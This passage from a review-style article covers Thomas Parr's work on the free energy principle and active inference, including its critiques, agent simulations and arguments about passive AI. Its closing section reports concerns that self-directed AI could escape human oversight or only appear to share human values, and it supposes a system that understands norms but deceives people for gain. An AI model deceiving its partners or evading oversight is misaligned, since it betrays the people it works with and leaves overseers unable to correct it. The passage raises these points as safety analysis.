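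Supporters of the free energy principle defend it as mathematics, and two groups have questioned whether that mathematics is correct. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined an early version that Friston had published in 2013. Its key step was a lemma that the inside of a system with a Markov blanket will appear to infer what is outside. They constructed counterexamples, systems that met the stated conditions but did not behave as the lemma required. The exchange was friendly, and Biehl and his colleagues thanked Friston and Parr for comments on a draft.

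Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They focused on solenoidal flow, the part of a system's motion that circulates among equally probable states, as water does in a whirlpool. Whether the lemma holds depends on which parts of the system this flow connects. They also distinguished exact from approximate inference. The reply clarifies the conditions under which the argument works, and those conditions require more of a system than having a boundary and persisting.

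In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how often such conditions hold in linear systems, which are simple enough to solve exactly. They found that the conditions held only in a narrow range of cases. They also objected that the argument wrongly equates the motion of a system's average state with the average of its motions. The two can differ because a system's past affects where it goes next.

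Parr responded with a short comment, *Inferential dynamics*, cited in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022). Other defenders conceded some points. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about the motion of the most probable state, but argued that the critics had misread the relation between surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, conceded more, calling the critics' derivations largely correct on the two points he discussed. He agreed that the principle's usual version, which deals with the probabilities of states, is unsuitable for certain simple systems, but conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power.

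The critics therefore led their opponents to narrow the claims of the older version and look for a better one. Their criticism weakens the high road, where the principle is supposed to explain why living things must behave as if they were making inferences. Parr's models of neglect and movement depend only on the low road, so the soundness of the general argument does not determine whether they are right.

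### How Parr tells the history

Parr has recently written two histories of these ideas, which start in different places. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, introduced a special issue of the journal *Entropy* for Friston's 65th birthday. They begin with the statistics of brain scans and the general linear model:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the measured signal, X describes the experimental conditions, β is the size of their effects, and ε is noise. The authors regard this equation as a very simple generative model, because it describes how unseen effects produce data. The second formula, for dynamic causal modelling, adds interactions between brain regions over time. The third, generalised filtering, tracks a changing quantity together with its speed and acceleration. Under a simplifying assumption, this tool for analysing the brain becomes predictive coding, a theory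 that the brain sends predictions down to its sensory areas and corrects them with the errors that come back. The last two of the five formulas are for the free energy principle and expected free energy.

In their 2026 review, Friston and Parr begin much earlier, with Isaac Newton on the colours people see in dreams and Hermann von Helmholtz on perception as unconscious inference. They then pair Feynman's 1955 work with another paper from that year, which led to predictive coding as a way of compressing signals. Researchers applied the idea to the retina in the 1980s. In the 1990s the mathematician David Mumford proposed that higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower ones, and Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard developed the idea in a model of the visual cortex. Friston and Parr add precision and action to this account, then present each stage of the history as a special case of the free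 energy principle.

Participants wrote both histories, which lead smoothly to their own theory. Showing that an earlier idea is a special case of that theory is useful mathematics, but evidence for the special case doesn't automatically support the general theory. This gap in evidence is widest for planning, because experiments on predictive coding concern how the brain handles current sensations, while expected free energy concerns future observations. In the editorial, Parr and colleagues call expected free energy "an additional move" beyond the free energy principle. Sajid and colleagues likewise admit that their argument for choosing policies with low expected free energy doesn't settle how to construct that quantity. They chose a form that makes agents curious because they wanted to model curious agents.

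## Papers and public statements on artificial intelligence

In their work on artificial intelligence, Parr and his co-authors have also applied the idea that an agent should seek out its own evidence. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek and the philosopher Andy Clark compared the generative models of living creatures with those behind chatbots and image generators. They see intriguing similarities between the two, but argue that living creatures have a basis for understanding that passively trained systems lack.

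### The argument about passive AI

The argument starts from the premise that an animal needs its model to control its body and stay alive. The model must therefore predict what the animal will sense if it reaches, bites or runs, which ties the model to a particular body in particular surroundings.

Acting also lets an agent test its model. A child who wonders whether a cup is empty can tip it over and find out. A system that only receives data can learn that a prediction was wrong, but it cannot choose an experiment that would distinguish between two explanations.

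In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, a 2025 commentary in *EMBO Reports*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston added the premise that organisms learn what is good or bad for them by sensing their own internal state, such as hunger or cold. The organisms' models therefore represent what matters to them from the start.

The last premise concerns generative AI systems, which developers train almost exclusively on text, images and video made by people. According to the 2025 commentary, these systems cannot choose what to read or ignore, cannot direct their own learning and have no intentions.

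In 2024 the five authors concluded that testing a model by intervening in the world is "essential to the development of genuine understanding". The commentary's three authors are more cautious. They accept that agency may be unnecessary if the training data are large and varied enough, and that for many jobs it may not matter whether a robot understands anything as long as it works.

### AI systems that act

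The premise about AI is outdated. By 2026, AI systems could search the web, run programs, read the error messages and try again, and developers were training them by reinforcement learning on the results of the systems' own actions. Such a system chooses what to open, and it does an experiment when it runs a program to find out which of two explanations for a fault is right.

Pezzulo and his co-authors partly anticipated this. Their commentary mentions future agents that search the web and trade goods, and gives the example of a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works. If a coach without a body can learn by interacting, so can a system that writes and tests software, and the difference between AI and animals becomes one of degree.

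Some of that difference remains. Most systems still begin with passive training on human-made data. Developers also usually fix a network's parameters before releasing it, so a deployed system retains what it learned from a failed attempt only in its working context or notes, while an animal keeps learning all its life. Both are current engineering practices that developers could change.

The commentary also warns that learning exclusively from human data may limit a system to what people know and express. This limit doesn't apply when a system can get new evidence by running a program or checking a proof. It is more serious for robots, which must cope with friction, wear and delays, and whose real-world practice is slow and expensive.

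*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for* (2025) classes AI systems as semi-autonomous because they still do not have to keep themselves alive and their goals come largely from developers and users. It reserves full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, at present arguably only organisms. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) examined the extensions that make language models agent-like and concluded that a language model itself does not qualify as an agent.

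Supporters of active inference have argued that understanding might not depend on having a life to protect. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) proposes that minimising expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own, and so a world that means something to it. The paper also considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of autonomy, as a simulated storm is only a model of a storm, and that real autonomy requires a material body.

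The premises about living creatures, including the one about value, therefore still hold. The success of training by trial and error supports the claim that acting is a good way to learn, but the claim that AI is passive no longer holds for systems that use tools. Neither article includes a test showing that a system with no stake in its own survival must fail to understand something. Without such a test, "genuine" understanding may mean only the kind that animals have.

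### Three grades of behaviour

Parr has also co-authored technical papers on how to build agents that plan and experiment. Many of his co-authors on these papers work at VERSES, an AI company in Los Angeles. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* has 13 authors, nine of whom list VERSES as an affiliation. A 2025 paper on artificial reasoning has seven, and all except Parr list VERSES. Parr lists only Oxford on both papers. Both papers declare no conflicts of interest.

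In 2022 researchers reported that a culture of neurons had learned to play the video game Pong. They called its behaviour sentient, which other scientists disputed. Friston and colleagues responded with the paper on intentional behaviour, a 2023 preprint that a journal published in 2025, in which they defined three grades of behaviour.

| Grade | How the agent chooses an action | Their example |
|---|---|---|
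| Reactive | Responds without predicting what its action will lead to | A thermostat |
| Sentient | Predicts what it would sense after each possible action | Perhaps an insect |
| Intentional | Works back from a goal that may be many steps away | Perhaps a mammal |

They leave open whether a system that is "sentient" by this definition feels anything.

An intentional agent adds a second cost, H, to expected free energy, G:

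P(u) ∝ exp[−G(u) − H(u)]

P(u) is the probability of choosing action u. To find H, the agent works backward from its goal. It lists every state from which it could reach the goal in one move, then the states one move further back, and continues until the list includes its present state. Any action that would take it off the route gets a large penalty. The agent can then reach a distant goal by looking only one move ahead.

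In the Pong simulation, the team gave an agent a five-by-six screen without the information that it controlled the paddle. It got no reward for hitting the ball, but whenever it missed, it received random sensory input, as in some of the experiments with neurons. It learned that misses led to unpredictable sensations and began to avoid missing. Within about two minutes of simulated time, it managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider, shallower screen, its rallies never exceeded four hits because it had to move the paddle before a miss was imminent. When the team made hitting the ball a goal, the agent played this harder version fluently after about three minutes. The real neurons never played that well, so the team suggest that their behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

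A second simulation shows how goals and preferences interact. An agent that disliked black squares explored a maze of black and white squares, then received a target to reach. It took a short cut across one black square when its dislike was mild, but went the long way round when its dislike was strong.

The largest gain came in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves coloured balls between three towers to match a target pattern. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. The agent without an explicit goal failed whenever the solution took five moves or more. The agent that worked backwards solved all 100, including some that needed at least eight moves.

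This is a clear demonstration, but the puzzle has only 360 arrangements, and the agent started with information about which moves connected them. Working backwards from a goal is a standard technique from dynamic programming, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge. They compared their agent only with a version that lacked the technique, so the result doesn't show how the agent compares with other planning programs.

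They also claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. Their strongest example is the neurons, since nobody knows what a culture in a dish would find rewarding. But the systems they class as reactive are mainly those that learn which action brings reward without modelling its consequences. Other reinforcement learners simulate possible futures before acting, as the paper mentions, and don't fit the reactive grade.

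Their definition also excludes what they call an "unexplainable neural network" from acting intentionally, on the grounds that it has no precise model of the hidden states of its world. This inference is hasty, because a network may contain such a model even if people can't explain the network.

### Discovering a rule by experiment

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to discover the rules of a game. The agent faces three coloured balls, can look at only one at a time, and has to choose a colour. If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green; if it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball; and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent prefers being told it is correct and strongly dislikes being told it is wrong.

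The agent begins with 81 candidate rules. In each rule, one of the three positions is the cue, and each of the cue's three colours points to one of the three balls. There are three possible cues and 27 ways to match colours to balls, which gives 81 rules. Without these restrictions, there would be 2 to the power of 432 possible rules.

In earlier models the agent sought information about the current state of the world and the parameters of its model. In the new model it also seeks information about which candidate rule is true. Before each move the agent estimates how much the result would shift its beliefs about the rules. At first it makes a choice on nearly every move, because being told "wrong" is as informative as being told "correct". Once it calculates the odds in favour of one rule as more than about nine million to one, it commits to that rule and plays to win.

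The team ran 64 games with the full model, then repeated them with parts of the curiosity removed.

| What the agent seeks information about | Average trials to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The balls, the model's parameters and the rule | 19.4 | 150 |
| The balls only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| Nothing | About half the games still unsolved after 64 trials | 51 |

Curiosity clearly helped, but in one of the 64 games the full agent committed to a wrong rule after only six trials. Such a mistake would have been almost impossible in so few games if the agent had calculated the odds accurately, so its approximate calculation can make it badly overconfident. The team think this might be useful in research on schizophrenia, where patients tend to jump to conclusions.

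ARC-AGI-3, a challenge in which a system has to discover the rules of a game without prior information about them, inspired the work. Friston and colleagues say they address only a small part of it. Their agent's model of the game was already complete except for the rule for correct answers, and its list of possible rules included the true one. They did not test the agent on the challenge itself or compare it with other AI systems.

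The paper also makes the broader claim that a system can learn to infer but "cannot learn to be curious". The reasoning is that the value of information depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed link from observation to action can capture it. This is true of a system that responds only to its latest observation, but a network that receives its whole history of observations could in principle track what it doesn't yet know and learn to explore accordingly.

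### What the theory of consciousness requires

None of these agents has to be conscious. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, which Parr wrote with eight others, sets a stricter condition for consciousness than minimising free energy, which all behaviour is supposed to do, even when it is unconscious. The paper equates what someone is conscious of with what their brain infers about the world, the body or itself. A person's experience can therefore change only if one of these inferences changes.

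Most beliefs of this kind stay unconscious. A belief becomes conscious when it can guide a choice between distinct courses of action, such as reporting that a light was on or off, even if it never does. It also has to be precise enough to separate the alternatives and last longer than the moment-to-moment flow of sensation.

The authors consider this condition necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains. They do not discuss machines and are agnostic about systems "vastly different to ourselves". The paper gives no grounds for calling a program conscious, or for ruling that out, even if the program chooses between courses of action and so might appear to meet the condition.

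The theory is also hard to test in people. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from December 2025, notes that one conscious perception without any active inference would challenge a strong version of the theory. However, it might be impossible to remove all active inference without making the person unconscious. The paper therefore proposes a weaker test of whether reducing active inference slows or prevents changes in what people perceive.

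### Parr's public statements

Parr gave interviews to two podcasts in 2024, *Machine Learning Street Talk* and *Invisible Machines*. His 2026 essay for general readers has the subheading "Humans run inference just like AI", though an editor may have written it. The subheading leaves out a difference emphasised in *Generating meaning*, which Parr co-wrote, that action separates living creatures from generative AI.

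Parr, Pezzulo and Friston made several statements about AI safety in the 2025 commentary. Because the statements are joint, they show what Parr was willing to endorse but not which concerns he would put first. Friston's separate views on AI are not evidence of Parr's.

In their commentary, Pezzulo and colleagues write that systems which learn by acting on their own offer people fewer opportunities for oversight, and that keeping them safe will take more effort. Such systems might develop strategies or ways of understanding the world that people cannot follow. They also warn that fluent conversation can make a system seem to share human values when it does not. They want developers to address alignment early in a system's design, but do not propose any law or regulation.

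As a remedy, they suggest that AI systems learn alongside people, much as children do, so that the systems acquire human norms together with their knowledge of the world. They accept that a system trained this way might lack some superhuman abilities, and they call the approach largely unexplored. The proposal has a gap, because understanding people's norms is different from caring about them. A con artist also learns among people and needs to understand very well what they believe and value. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that systems trained this way behave well even when they could gain by deceiving their partners.
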